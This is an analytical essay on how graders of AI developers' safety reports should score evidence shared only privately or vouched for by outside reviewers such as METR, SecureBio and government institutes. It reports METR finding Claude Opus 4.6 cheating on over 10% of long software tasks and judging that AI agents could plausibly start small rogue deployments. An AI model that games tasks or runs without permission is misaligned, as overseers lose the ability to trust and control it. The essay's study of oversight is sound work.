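In April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation of AI* (2025) reported that when journalists asked about government testing, Google's reply did not address whether the UK or US institute had evaluated the model. It added that Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute. In July, a member of the UK parliament asked the government to assess Google's compliance. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records minister Feryal Clark's reply that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that UK AISI was in discussions with all major developers.

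After the parliamentarians' letter, Google told several outlets that its models undergo rigorous safety checks "as part of our development process", including by UK AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*). Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on March 25, although most people would take the earlier statement to mean that UK AISI tested the model before the public could use it.

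The two answers are compatible if Google counts the months after an experimental release as development. The parliamentarians rejected that reading because Google had made the model available to all its free users within days. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to state which agencies tested each model and exactly when. Google could have settled most of the dispute in April by saying when the testing took place.

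It is harder to say whether Google broke its promises. The Seoul text doesn't require companies to give an institute a model before release, so the late handover doesn't clearly breach it. The stronger complaint is that Google didn't explain the institute's role, which it had promised to do in clause VIII. Google says it kept its commitments.

Google confirmed that UK AISI received the model, and Google's general statement implies that the institute checked it, but there is still no public evidence of what the checks covered or found. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Future of Life Institute lists three outside testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and no government institute.

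### xAI's unnamed testers

In its survey for the previous edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about outside testing before release. xAI replied that it had commissioned such testing, but didn't say from whom. Its other answers were detailed:

- The testers had a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.
- They had access for more than five weeks.
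- They finished before xAI's staff began using the model widely.
- They could publish their findings after the company had reviewed them.

The five weeks that xAI reported was the longest access in the comparison. Google reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI reported two to three weeks for GPT-5. However, OpenAI named nine testers, and one of them, METR, had published a full report. xAI didn't name its testers, so nobody outside the company could ask them whether they had really had five weeks. The testers were allowed to publish, but readers didn't know whose publications to look for.

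xAI may have had a reason for leaving out the names. Some testers prefer not to appear in public, and a government body might ask for confidentiality. But xAI could have said so, or at least said whether the testers were a company, a university or a state institute. As it stands, the answer shows only that xAI claimed to have paid for or arranged outside tests. It didn't answer the 2026 survey, and the Future of Life Institute found no details of outside testing in its safety report on Grok 4.1.

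Google also didn't name the individual testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reports. It eventually gave some names to a journalist, which made its claim easier to check than xAI's. But a grader who read only the companies' documents would have had to treat the two claims alike.

### The EU Code's two versions

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes private disclosure part of the reporting process. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to submit a full report on each model that could pose what the EU calls systemic risk. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. Developers also agree to publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary describes the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, and the developer may remove anything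 that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The filing deserves more credit than an ordinary claim of private sharing, because signatories have agreed to standards for the work behind it. The Future of Life Institute notes that signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation and bring in qualified outside evaluators. They can skip the evaluators if a comparable model has already proved safe or if they can't find any after a reasonable effort. The EU AI Act also gives the Commission legal powers that UK AISI lacks, including the power to demand information and fine developers.

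A grader can learn from these standards what the full report should contain, but not whether it does. The AI Office's receipt of a report is also not a judgment of its quality. A developer could file a poor report on time, and the public might not find out unless the Commission took action and announced it.

A grader should score the public summary on its contents, like any other safety report, and give no points for the longer unpublished version. Otherwise a developer could publish two pages, cite the 200 it had sent to EU regulators, and score as well as a competitor that published all 200. The grader can still record that the developer filed a full report, which is relevant to whether it keeps its promises. The AI Safety Index has a separate indicator for signing the Code, and this information fits better there than in the marks for elicitation or test results.

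California's confidential filings on internal use raise the same issue, with the difference that state law requires them.

### Should private sharing earn any credit?

The best argument for giving credit is that a state institute may be able to judge the results better than the public can. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that state bodies can draw on national security information that other evaluators don't have. A government biologist who knows which weapons real groups have tried to make could spot a weakness in a test that academics would miss. OpenAI also reports that it has no financial ties to UK AISI or CAISI, apart from the free model access it offers all evaluators.

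Private sharing can also make a model safer. According to Ticong, Anthropic changed its defences in response to findings from earlier government tests. If UK AISI finds a way past a safeguard and tells the developer privately, the developer can fix it before anyone else hears about it. If the finding is published, an attacker might read it before the developer has fixed the problem.

The main argument against crediting these claims is that readers can't check them. In the Gemini case, readers couldn't even establish the order of events until the company chose to reveal it. An institute that relies on voluntary access also has a reason to avoid correcting a developer in public. UK AISI sometimes publishes bad news anyway, as it did in its report on Mythos 5. Anthropic then withheld its next model from UK AISI. No public evidence connects the two events, but other institutes may suspect a connection.

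An institute may also lack the time to find a problem or the power to act on it. Suppose 20 out of every 100 new models have a serious flaw, the institute has time to find half of the flaws, and developers fix half of those it finds. Five models get fixed, and 15 are released with their flaws. If the institute had time to find 90% of the flaws and could block a release until the developer fixed them, only two models would be released with flaws. In both cases, a developer could truthfully say that a government institute tested its model before release.

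Credit would also depend on where a company is based and whom its government trusts. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, so it might earn a point for showing the model to CAISI, while a European developer with similar security concerns might have no equivalent institute to go to. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to a government ministry, had evaluated an earlier model for "general safety issues". A grader who accepts UK AISI's involvement but not the academy's needs a better reason than which country each is in, such as a difference in their records of publishing methods and unfavourable results.

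These objections are decisive for a public score but weaker for a grade meant to measure safety work. For such a grade, a claim that names the institute, the model version and the dates is some evidence that the work took place, because the institute could contradict it. A claim that mentions only an unnamed "government organisation" is much weaker evidence, because no particular institute has a reason to object.

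### How the Open Budget Survey treats internal documents

The International Budget Partnership, a nonprofit, faced a similar choice in its Open Budget Survey, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on how much budget information they publish. The survey covers eight documents that governments should produce during the budget cycle, from an early statement of plans to the final audit.

If a government produces a document only for internal use, the survey treats it as unavailable to the public. Suppose one country's finance ministry writes a detailed mid-year review and sends it only to other ministers, while another country's ministry writes no review. Both countries get zero on the questions about the review's contents. Ministers in the first country may well make better decisions because of the review, but citizens can't read or use it.

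The researchers still record whether a missing document was produced for internal use or not produced at all, so reformers know what to ask for. A country that already has the document could raise its score almost at once by putting it online, while one that doesn't would have to produce it first.

A rubric for safety reports could do the same. If a developer says it gave its elicitation methods to UK AISI, the grader would enter zero for elicitation in the public score and add the note "reportedly shared with UK AISI". A separate criterion could then give full credit to a developer that states which body received what, when, and for which model version, and whether that body ran its own tests and is allowed to publish. Those facts would rarely help an attacker, and a developer that shared nothing could get the same credit by saying so.

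The comparison fails for content that is dangerous to publish. A finance ministry can usually publish its mid-year review without putting anyone in danger, so a zero rightly encourages it to publish. A developer whose test results include a recipe for a nerve agent should never publish the recipe, whatever the score. For that kind of content, the grader needs a second, attested score, which would depend on what the institute was willing to confirm.

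## Attestations and other ways to check private evidence

Readers can't check a laboratory protocol that a developer has good reason to keep secret, but they can hear from someone who has read it. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, allows an outsider's statement to replace the missing text.

### How STREAM's rule works

STREAM offers developers a way to avoid losing credit when they won't publish, for example, the 12 prompts that drew the most dangerous answers out of a model.

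1. The developer leaves the prompts out of its report because it believes they could threaten national security, reveal proprietary methods or otherwise be inappropriate to publish.
2. It states in the report that it gave these specific prompts to an independent party, such as a government AI institute.
3. The institute provides a statement about the prompts, which the developer includes in the report.
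4. The grader doesn't penalise the report for the missing prompts.

McCaslin and colleagues expect developers to need something like this particularly for two kinds of detail, one of which is ways around a model's safeguards. A report should state whether the testers tried to get past the safeguards and, for full credit, how hard they tried, but it can omit methods that would help an attacker. In a sample text, a fictional developer reports that its staff spent 240 hours developing 47 jailbreaking techniques (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and 39 ways past its content filters, but doesn't describe any of them. Readers can still judge the effort from these numbers, so they have less need of a reviewer.

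The other is elicitation, where a developer can sometimes prove that its testers worked hard only by revealing sensitive details. In those cases, McCaslin and colleagues want the report to include an outsider's attestation that the work was rigorous. Developers may also use attestations for any other detail they reasonably believe the public shouldn't have.

### Gaps in the rule

McCaslin and colleagues give government institutes as an example of an independent party but don't define independence, so a consultancy that earns most of its income from the developer could claim to qualify. They also require only that the statement be "relevant" to the withheld information. A reviewer who wrote "We discussed the company's testing methods" would arguably meet that requirement without having read any prompts.

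The rules are inconsistent about what happens if the recipient says nothing. Under the general rule, the developer gets no relief unless the recipient makes a statement. For ways around safeguards, however, a footnote asks only that the developer share the details with at least one third party, so the developer's unsupported claim to have done so would be enough. A grader should apply the general rule here too, as Reed and colleagues did when they accepted omissions only if a third party had vouched for the material.

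The institute's statement matters because it replaces the readers' own check. Without it, readers have no check at all, even if the developer couldn't get a busy institute to write one.

The rule also doesn't settle how graders should treat an unfavourable statement. An institute might read the prompts and conclude that the testers barely tried. Since STREAM grades reporting and not the quality of the tests, this statement should excuse the omission as well as praise would. But McCaslin and colleagues ask for attestations of "elicitation rigor", which that institute couldn't honestly provide. Graders should accept critical statements anyway, because developers would otherwise look for reviewers who are easy to please.

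Timing is a more practical problem. STREAM counts only what is in the report, so the reviewer has to finish before the developer publishes. A better rule would let the developer add the reviewer's statement later and have the grader rescore the report.

McCaslin and colleagues' own sample text shows how a developer can cite expert reviewers without providing a statement from them. Their fictional developer writes that six US government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods and confirmed its risk rating. The experts are unnamed, and readers see only the developer's summary of their opinion. The sample illustrates a different criterion, on how developers weigh their evidence, but a developer that copied it to justify an omission would be making another unsupported claim.

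### What an attestation should contain

An attestation is useful if readers can tell which gap it fills and how much to trust it. Six facts are usually enough to judge both. The last column of the table shows how METR handled each one in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6.

| What the reviewer should state | Why readers need it | METR's review |
|---|---|---|
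| What it saw | To match the statement to a gap in the report | Five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| What it did not see or judge | To avoid assuming that it checked everything | METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published each fact it shared in private messages |
| Time and access | To know how thorough it could have been | A small team worked from February 11 to March 4, and could question staff on Slack |
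| Conclusion | To learn about its doubts as well as its verdict | The risk was very low but not negligible, though several supporting claims were weak |
| Payment and other ties | To judge its independence | A mutual nondisclosure agreement, with no mention of payment |
| Who could change the text | To know whether criticism could have disappeared | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it, and METR reworded one minor point |

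SecureBio has published rules that cover most of the same facts. The rules build on AEF-1, a standard SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio discloses which versions of a model it tested, how long it had them, who funded the work and whether it had enough access. The developer can read the report before publication and point out confidential business information for SecureBio to redact. The developer may not remove unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

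SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when the results are suitable for the public, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Other reviewers should do the same, because it is much easier to catch a developer quoting selectively when the reviewer's full text is online.

### A weak attestation and a strong one

Both examples below are invented. The first is a sentence in a developer's safety report:

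"The Calder Institute, an independent evaluator, reviewed our approach to biological testing and found it robust."

The second appears on the institute's own website, and the developer reproduces it in full:

"Between March 2 and March 13, two of our biologists read all 12 prompts that the company withheld from section 4.2 of its report. We used them to put 40 randomly chosen questions to the March 1 version of the model. It answered 23 correctly, compared with 22 in the company's own run. We did not see the data the company used for further training, and we did not examine its other tests. We consider the prompts thorough, but think a longer time limit could have raised the score. The company paid us a fixed fee of $40,000, agreed in advance, and has no other business with us. The company could remove dangerous details and trade secrets from this statement but could not change our conclusions,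 and it removed nothing."

| Fact | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | Fails: "our approach" could mean a slide presentation | Passes |
| What it did not see | Fails | Passes: the training data and the other tests |
| Time and access | Fails | Passes |
| Conclusion | Partly passes: a verdict with no reasons | Passes, and includes a criticism |
| Payment and ties | Fails: "independent" is the developer's word | Passes |
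| Who could change the text | Fails: the developer wrote it | Passes |

The weak version shouldn't excuse any omission. It isn't an attestation, because the institute hasn't said anything in public. If the institute posted the same sentence on its own website, that would be an attestation, but readers still wouldn't know whether anyone had read the prompts.

With the strong version, graders can excuse the missing prompts but not a missing description of the training data, which the institute didn't see. The developer would have to publish that description or ask the institute to look at the data too. The rerun also helps because it shows that the prompts work roughly as well as the developer claimed. With only 40 questions, it could expose a badly wrong score but not a small error.

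The statement is less than 130 words, and none of it would help an attacker or a competitor, so a developer can't cite confidentiality as a reason for offering only the weak version.

### What METR's reviews added

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) set the pattern for its later reviews of Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR its draft report with and without the redactions, so METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public.

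In March 2026, METR published two reviews of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. One covers the draft METR received on February 11, and the other covers the version Anthropic produced after seeing METR's criticisms. Anthropic's changes led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends the earlier review because it covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both is good practice, because readers with only the later review couldn't have told how many problems Anthropic had missed until METR pointed them out.

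METR also marks where private information changed its mind. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR objected that the company hadn't analysed why, but withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately. Readers don't know the explanation, but they know that a named reviewer with technical expertise found it good enough.

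A reviewer that relies entirely on the developer's evidence can be misled. METR reduced this risk by also using its own results. On one private set of long software tasks, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR cited cheating and other misbehaviour as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's tests would have caught every serious problem in the model.

Private access can also improve the public text. In its May review, METR adds that five of the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey had at first given answers that implied a higher risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, so METR suggested more accurate wording and prepared an updated review, assuming Anthropic would correct the report. METR (2026) promised a further review if the corrected version contained anything that materially affected its opinion.

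### When the developer can block a review

Anthropic had the right to veto both of METR's 2026 reviews. METR says this was because the process was still a pilot. In future, METR wants to limit developers to redactions.

A favourable review can still be useful even if the developer could have vetoed its publication. Suppose reviewers examine 100 safety reports, 20 of which contain a serious error. The reviewers catch 15 of the errors, criticise those reports and approve the other 85. Five of the approvals (6%) are mistaken. If the developers veto all 15 critical reviews, the 85 approvals remain just as reliable. However, readers lose the 15 warnings and can't distinguish those reports from ones that nobody reviewed.

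The approvals become less reliable if reviewers soften their criticism to avoid a veto. If they turn 10 of the 15 critical reviews into approvals, readers see 95 approvals, and 15 of them (16%) are mistaken.

Reviewers can guard against suppression by announcing a review when they start it. Anthropic allowed METR to do this, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. Softened findings are harder to detect. Reviewers may soften their findings even when the developer has no veto, because they want developers to keep working with them.

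For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

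The companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

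Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could also leave the project without an announcement. Readers of the report therefore can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its results. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

The report is also of limited use for grading any one safety report, because METR assessed the companies' internal use of AI and tried not to invite comparisons between them. METR didn't set out to confirm particular details that the companies had withheld from the public.

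### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access to its staff and systems, and so is more likely than an outside reviewer to hear about a test that every version of a report omits.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to bring in such evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes him saying that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

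Two people familiar with the negotiations, however, told Reuters that as recently as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about losing trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

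On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that the company is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
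|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR can now publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without a veto. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. Such a statement would let a grader spot an abusive redaction that the five facts about a gap couldn't reveal.

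SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. SecureBio's rules bar developers from redacting unfavourable results, but Anthropic could use its approval right to block the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. Until then, a grader should treat a missing SecureBio review as unexplained, not as a sign that SecureBio found nothing wrong.

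This outside review also came late. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, had the authority to request an external review but hadn't done so when thezvi wrote about the August report.

OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and an attestation from an embedded evaluator should state whether the evaluator could hold them.

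### Paid reviewers

The developer is often the obvious one to pay for this work. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts no money for other assessments. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.

A fixed fee puts less pressure on an evaluator than a larger business relationship does. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

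According to Clubic, Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose business by publishing something damaging. A grader doesn't need to reject its findings for that reason. Criticism from Faculty would be especially credible, while praise would need more support from published methods or a second reviewer.

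*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also recommends waiting periods for people moving between audit roles and the industry, and research into payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Few of these safeguards would help if an attestation didn't reveal who had paid for it.

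### Too few reviewers

CNBC describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. Their reviews take time. METR began its May review on March 6 and published it nine weeks later, on May 8, although it covered only one section of Anthropic's risk report. In the meantime, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review doesn't cover.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold and to withdraw those conclusions automatically when the conditions change. A grader can apply a simple version of this now by accepting an attestation only for the model version named in it.

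Some ways of protecting secrets would worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have discussed preventing an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would stop leaks to competitors, but each company would tie up one of the few qualified groups. Companies would also be harder to compare, since different reviewers would have examined them.

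Smaller developers may struggle to find a reviewer, so requiring attestations could favour large or well-connected companies. Narrow attestations would help, because reading 12 prompts takes far less work than reviewing a whole risk report. Several small developers could also share the cost of hiring a biologist with the right background, or a university biosafety team could do the review. The grader could also read the withheld text under a confidentiality agreement, but it would then have to disclose its own ties and limits like any other reviewer.

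The disadvantage is also smaller than it looks, because a developer with a less capable model usually has fewer dangerous details to hide. McCaslin and colleagues let such a developer put its results in context by comparing them with a stronger model's. The developer can make this comparison in public, and needs a reviewer only for what it can't safely publish.

### How much assurance an audit provides

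An attestation about 12 prompts is narrow by design. Brundage and colleagues propose much broader audits, in which outside experts check a company's safety and security claims and assess its practices as a whole. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit supports.

- AAL-1 represents the best of current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for developers of highly capable models in general.
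- AAL-2 requires more private information, relies less on the company's own statements and covers more of the company's risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Current attestations therefore can't rule out that a developer deliberately misled its reviewer, for example by hiding a second set of results. This is a reason to describe an attested fact as "confirmed by a reviewer with this access" rather than just "verified". Attestations are still worth considering, because a developer takes a much bigger risk by deceiving a named expert than by leaving out a paragraph.

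Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish summaries or redacted versions of audits while boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full text. Outside graders would then have to deal with redactions in the auditor's report as well. To check the auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States.

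An earlier proposal would have given auditors a more direct role. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out seven criteria for grading companies' safety frameworks from A to F. It suggests three ways to apply them: surveys of outside researchers, Delphi studies (in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and grade again) and audits. In an audit, the auditor would apply the rubric with access to confidential information and key staff.

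With this arrangement, the outside grader doesn't have to interpret someone else's statement about hidden evidence. But readers get a letter grade they can't check, and Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively. If one auditor gave Google a B and another gave OpenAI a C, the difference might come from the auditors rather than the companies. If the auditors instead reported specific facts, one outside grader could apply the same standard to both companies.

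### Committing to a hidden text

A developer can use a cryptographic hash to make one kind of claim about a secret document checkable without any reviewer. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. With the widely used SHA-256 function, it is always 64 characters long. The word "hello" gives a hash that starts with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work backwards from a hash to a long, unpredictable text.

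The developer can use this to commit to a text without revealing it.

1. It writes the text and adds a long random string to the end.
2. It calculates the hash of the whole file and publishes it.
3. When the danger has passed, it publishes the file, including the random string.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash again. If it matches, the developer hasn't changed a single character since step 2.

The random string prevents guessing. Without it, if the hidden text were only a whole-number percentage, an outsider could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

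Hashes suit software vulnerabilities because the secrecy is temporary. Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws is hard to check while the flaws remain unfixed, since describing them would help attackers. A company can publish a hash of each bug report immediately and the report itself once the flaw is fixed. Readers can then confirm that the company had written that exact report by the time it published the hash.

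Readers can't confirm from the hash that the description was true. A false bug report, or one about a trivial flaw, also produces a valid hash. The hash doesn't show that an AI model found the flaw, or that the company hasn't left out other information. If the company never publishes the file, readers learn almost nothing from the hash.

Hashes also don't prevent selective disclosure. A company could publish 1,000 hashes and later reveal only the 50 most impressive files. A reviewer can prevent this by choosing the 50 at random and examining them in confidence. If all 50 are genuine, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the 1,000 are bogus. Combining hashes with random checks is stronger than using either alone, because the company can't rewrite the files after learning which ones the reviewer has chosen.

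Hashes could also strengthen STREAM's criterion on advance registration. If a developer's thresholds are too sensitive to publish, it could post a hash of them before the test and reveal the thresholds afterwards. It should publish only one clearly labelled hash, because with several it could commit to both a strict threshold and a lenient one and later reveal whichever suited the result.

A reviewer can include a hash in its attestation to identify the file it read. This would have been useful in METR's March review, because METR expected the public version of Anthropic's report to be similar but not identical to the one it had reviewed. An official who later obtained the unredacted file could use the hash to check whether it was the version METR had seen.

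## How scoring rules change what developers publish

A developer that knows how a grader treats missing content can write its next report with that in mind. A rule that is fair to one finished report may therefore give developers a bad reason to withhold content from later ones, or to publish something they shouldn't.

### One report, four scores

In this hypothetical example, a grader scores a developer's published report on 20 criteria. The score is the average credit over all 20, using STREAM's marks of 1, 0.5 and 0. The columns show four ways of treating missing content.

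| Treatment | Criteria | Only public content counts | Attested content counts too | Bare claims count as well | Missing items leave the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Partly published | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Withheld, with an attestation | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Withheld, with a bare claim | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Silent | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| **Score** | 20 | 11/20 = 55% | 14/20 = 70% | 16/20 = 80% | 11/12 = 92% |

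The developer's work and published text are the same in every column, so the 37-point gap between the lowest and highest scores comes entirely from the grader's rule.

A grader can also report a range. The score would stay at 55% if the eight missing items contained nothing the rubric asks for, and would rise to 19 out of 20, or 95%, if they contained everything, since the two partly published items would keep their half marks. The range shows readers how much of the result depends on content they can't see. Attestations narrow it by raising the bottom to 70%, but bare claims don't change it.

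The grader should publish only the two ends of the range. The midpoint, 75%, would give the developer half a point for every missing item, including the three it never mentioned.

Ranges also make it harder to rank developers. A competitor that published 14 items in full and said nothing about the other six would get 70% to 100%. It has shown the public more, but the grader can't say which developer would score higher if both revealed everything. The ranges describe the evidence accurately, but a newspaper would find them harder to use than a single grade such as a C+.

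### What may leave the denominator

The 92% is the least deserved of the four scores. Removing a withheld item from the total has the same effect as giving it the average mark of the remaining items, so the developer gets about 0.92 of a point for each item it withholds. It could raise its score to 100% by deleting its two partial answers, since only the ten complete ones would remain. A developer that fully answered one criterion and withheld the other 19 would also score 100%.

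A more cautious grader might remove only the items that a developer calls sensitive. In the example, this removes the three attested items and the two bare claims, leaving a score of 11 out of 15, or 73%. The developer can then write one sentence for each of its three silences, saying that the subject is too sensitive to discuss, and raise its score back to 92%, a gain of about six percentage points per sentence.

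Graders have to leave some criteria out of the total because they don't apply to every test. Under STREAM, 19 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with no human baseline, and 23 apply to a human-graded test with one. Reed and colleagues therefore used different totals for different tests. A report that at least partly met 11 criteria would get 58% on the shorter list and 48% on the longer one, so percentages for different kinds of test aren't directly comparable.

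McCaslin and colleagues limit the scope for abuse by replacing criteria where they can. For example, a developer without a human baseline is excused from three criteria but scored on two others. For criteria with no replacement, a grader could require a reason that readers can confirm from the report, such as that a test was multiple choice. Readers can't confirm a claim that a missing paragraph was dangerous.

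The Transparency Index always divides a company's points by 100, and undisclosed information normally earns no points, but there are exceptions. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues gave a company the point if it said that it lacked the information and named the party it depended on to get it. For instance, a developer that rents its computers from a cloud provider may not know how much energy they used. Wan and colleagues generally also gave the point if a contract prevented disclosure and the company was clear about the contract.

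The exception probably explains why Writer earned all five points for usage data and IBM earned four, even though no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. Both sell to businesses, and both told the graders that they lack usage information from the customers who deploy their models. A company can't publish what it doesn't have, so the points are defensible. The part of the exception about contracts is riskier, because a company chooses which contracts to sign. If graders of safety reports copied it, a developer could sign a confidentiality agreement with its evaluator and get credit for being unable to share the results. OpenAI's pre-release testing already involves non-disclosure agreements.

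### When a false claim pays

A simple model shows how much credit a grader can safely give for a bare claim. Suppose a developer never shared anything with an institute and cares only about its score. If it falsely says that it did, it gains the credit for the claim but risks a penalty if someone exposes it. Bluffing pays if

credit > chance of exposure × penalty.

With a 5% chance of exposure and a 2-point penalty, the expected loss from bluffing is 0.1 points, so any credit above 0.1 rewards it. If exposure also cancels the credit, the threshold rises only to about 0.105. To remove the incentive to fake a half-point claim, the grader would need to raise the penalty to 10 points or the chance of exposure to 25%. For a full-point claim with a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be 20 points, the total available in the example.

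Catching more false claims is more practical. A grader can email the institute named in the claim and ask whether it received the material. If this catches half of all false claims, the expected loss from making one is a full point, which is the most a developer can earn on any criterion. But the method fails if the institute won't answer or the developer doesn't name one.

Exaggeration is probably a bigger problem than lying. A developer could send an institute a two-page summary and truthfully write that it had shared its results. Nobody could expose this as false, so even a tiny credit would make the email worth sending. Laws against false statements, such as California's, make lying riskier, though they do little about statements that are true but misleading.

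The model does not account for conscience, and most developers may be unwilling to lie for a fraction of a point. However, a grader needs one rule for all developers and can't tell from a report which of them would lie.

It also assumes that developers know how much a claim will raise their score, which isn't true under every rubric. The Future of Life Institute doesn't set weights within the domains of its AI Safety Index, so a company can't calculate how much a sentence about private testing would help, and a panellist who finds the sentence evasive can mark the company down. This makes bluffing less attractive, but it also means an honest company can't tell whether an attestation would be worth the expense.

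### When an honest developer seeks an attestation

A developer that really did share its methods can say so for nothing. If it wants an attestation, it has to pay a reviewer, answer questions and perhaps delay its report. It will do this only if

credit for an attestation − cost of getting it > credit for a bare claim.

Suppose a reviewer's attestation earns a developer 1 point and costs the equivalent of 0.3 points. If a bare claim earns nothing, the developer gains 0.7 points by getting the attestation. If a bare claim earns 0.8 points, the developer does better without the attestation. If the same attestation costs a smaller developer the equivalent of 0.6 points, that developer will skip it once a bare claim earns more than 0.4.

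Credit for bare claims therefore encourages dishonest developers to bluff and gives honest ones less reason to seek confirmation. In the invented report, the developer scores 80% when bare claims count in full. It would still score 80% if it replaced its three attestations with bare claims, so it would have no reason to pay for attestations again the following year.

A credit of less than 0.1 would avoid most of the harm but add less than half a percentage point to a 20-criterion score. Giving no points and recording the claim in a note is simpler.

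### Should attested content earn full credit?

STREAM in effect gives full credit for sensitive details covered by an attestation, so that a developer that finds something dangerous doesn't score below one with nothing dangerous to report. If attested items earned only half credit, the developer in the example would get 62.5% instead of 70%. If all three items were hazardous, it couldn't safely recover the difference by publishing them.

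The case for giving attested content less credit than published content is that any interested scientist can check published content for mistakes, while an attestation rests on one reviewer. If both earn the same credit, developers have less reason to publish harmless details.

How much this matters depends on how much the developer loses by publishing. The example below has two details. The first is the design of an automated grader, which is harmless to the public but useful to competitors, so the developer loses the equivalent of 0.4 points by publishing it. The second is a set of prompts that get dangerous answers out of the model. The developer worries about misuse, so publishing them is equivalent to losing 0.7 points. For either detail, an attestation is equivalent to losing 0.3 points. Publication earns 1 point before these losses are subtracted.

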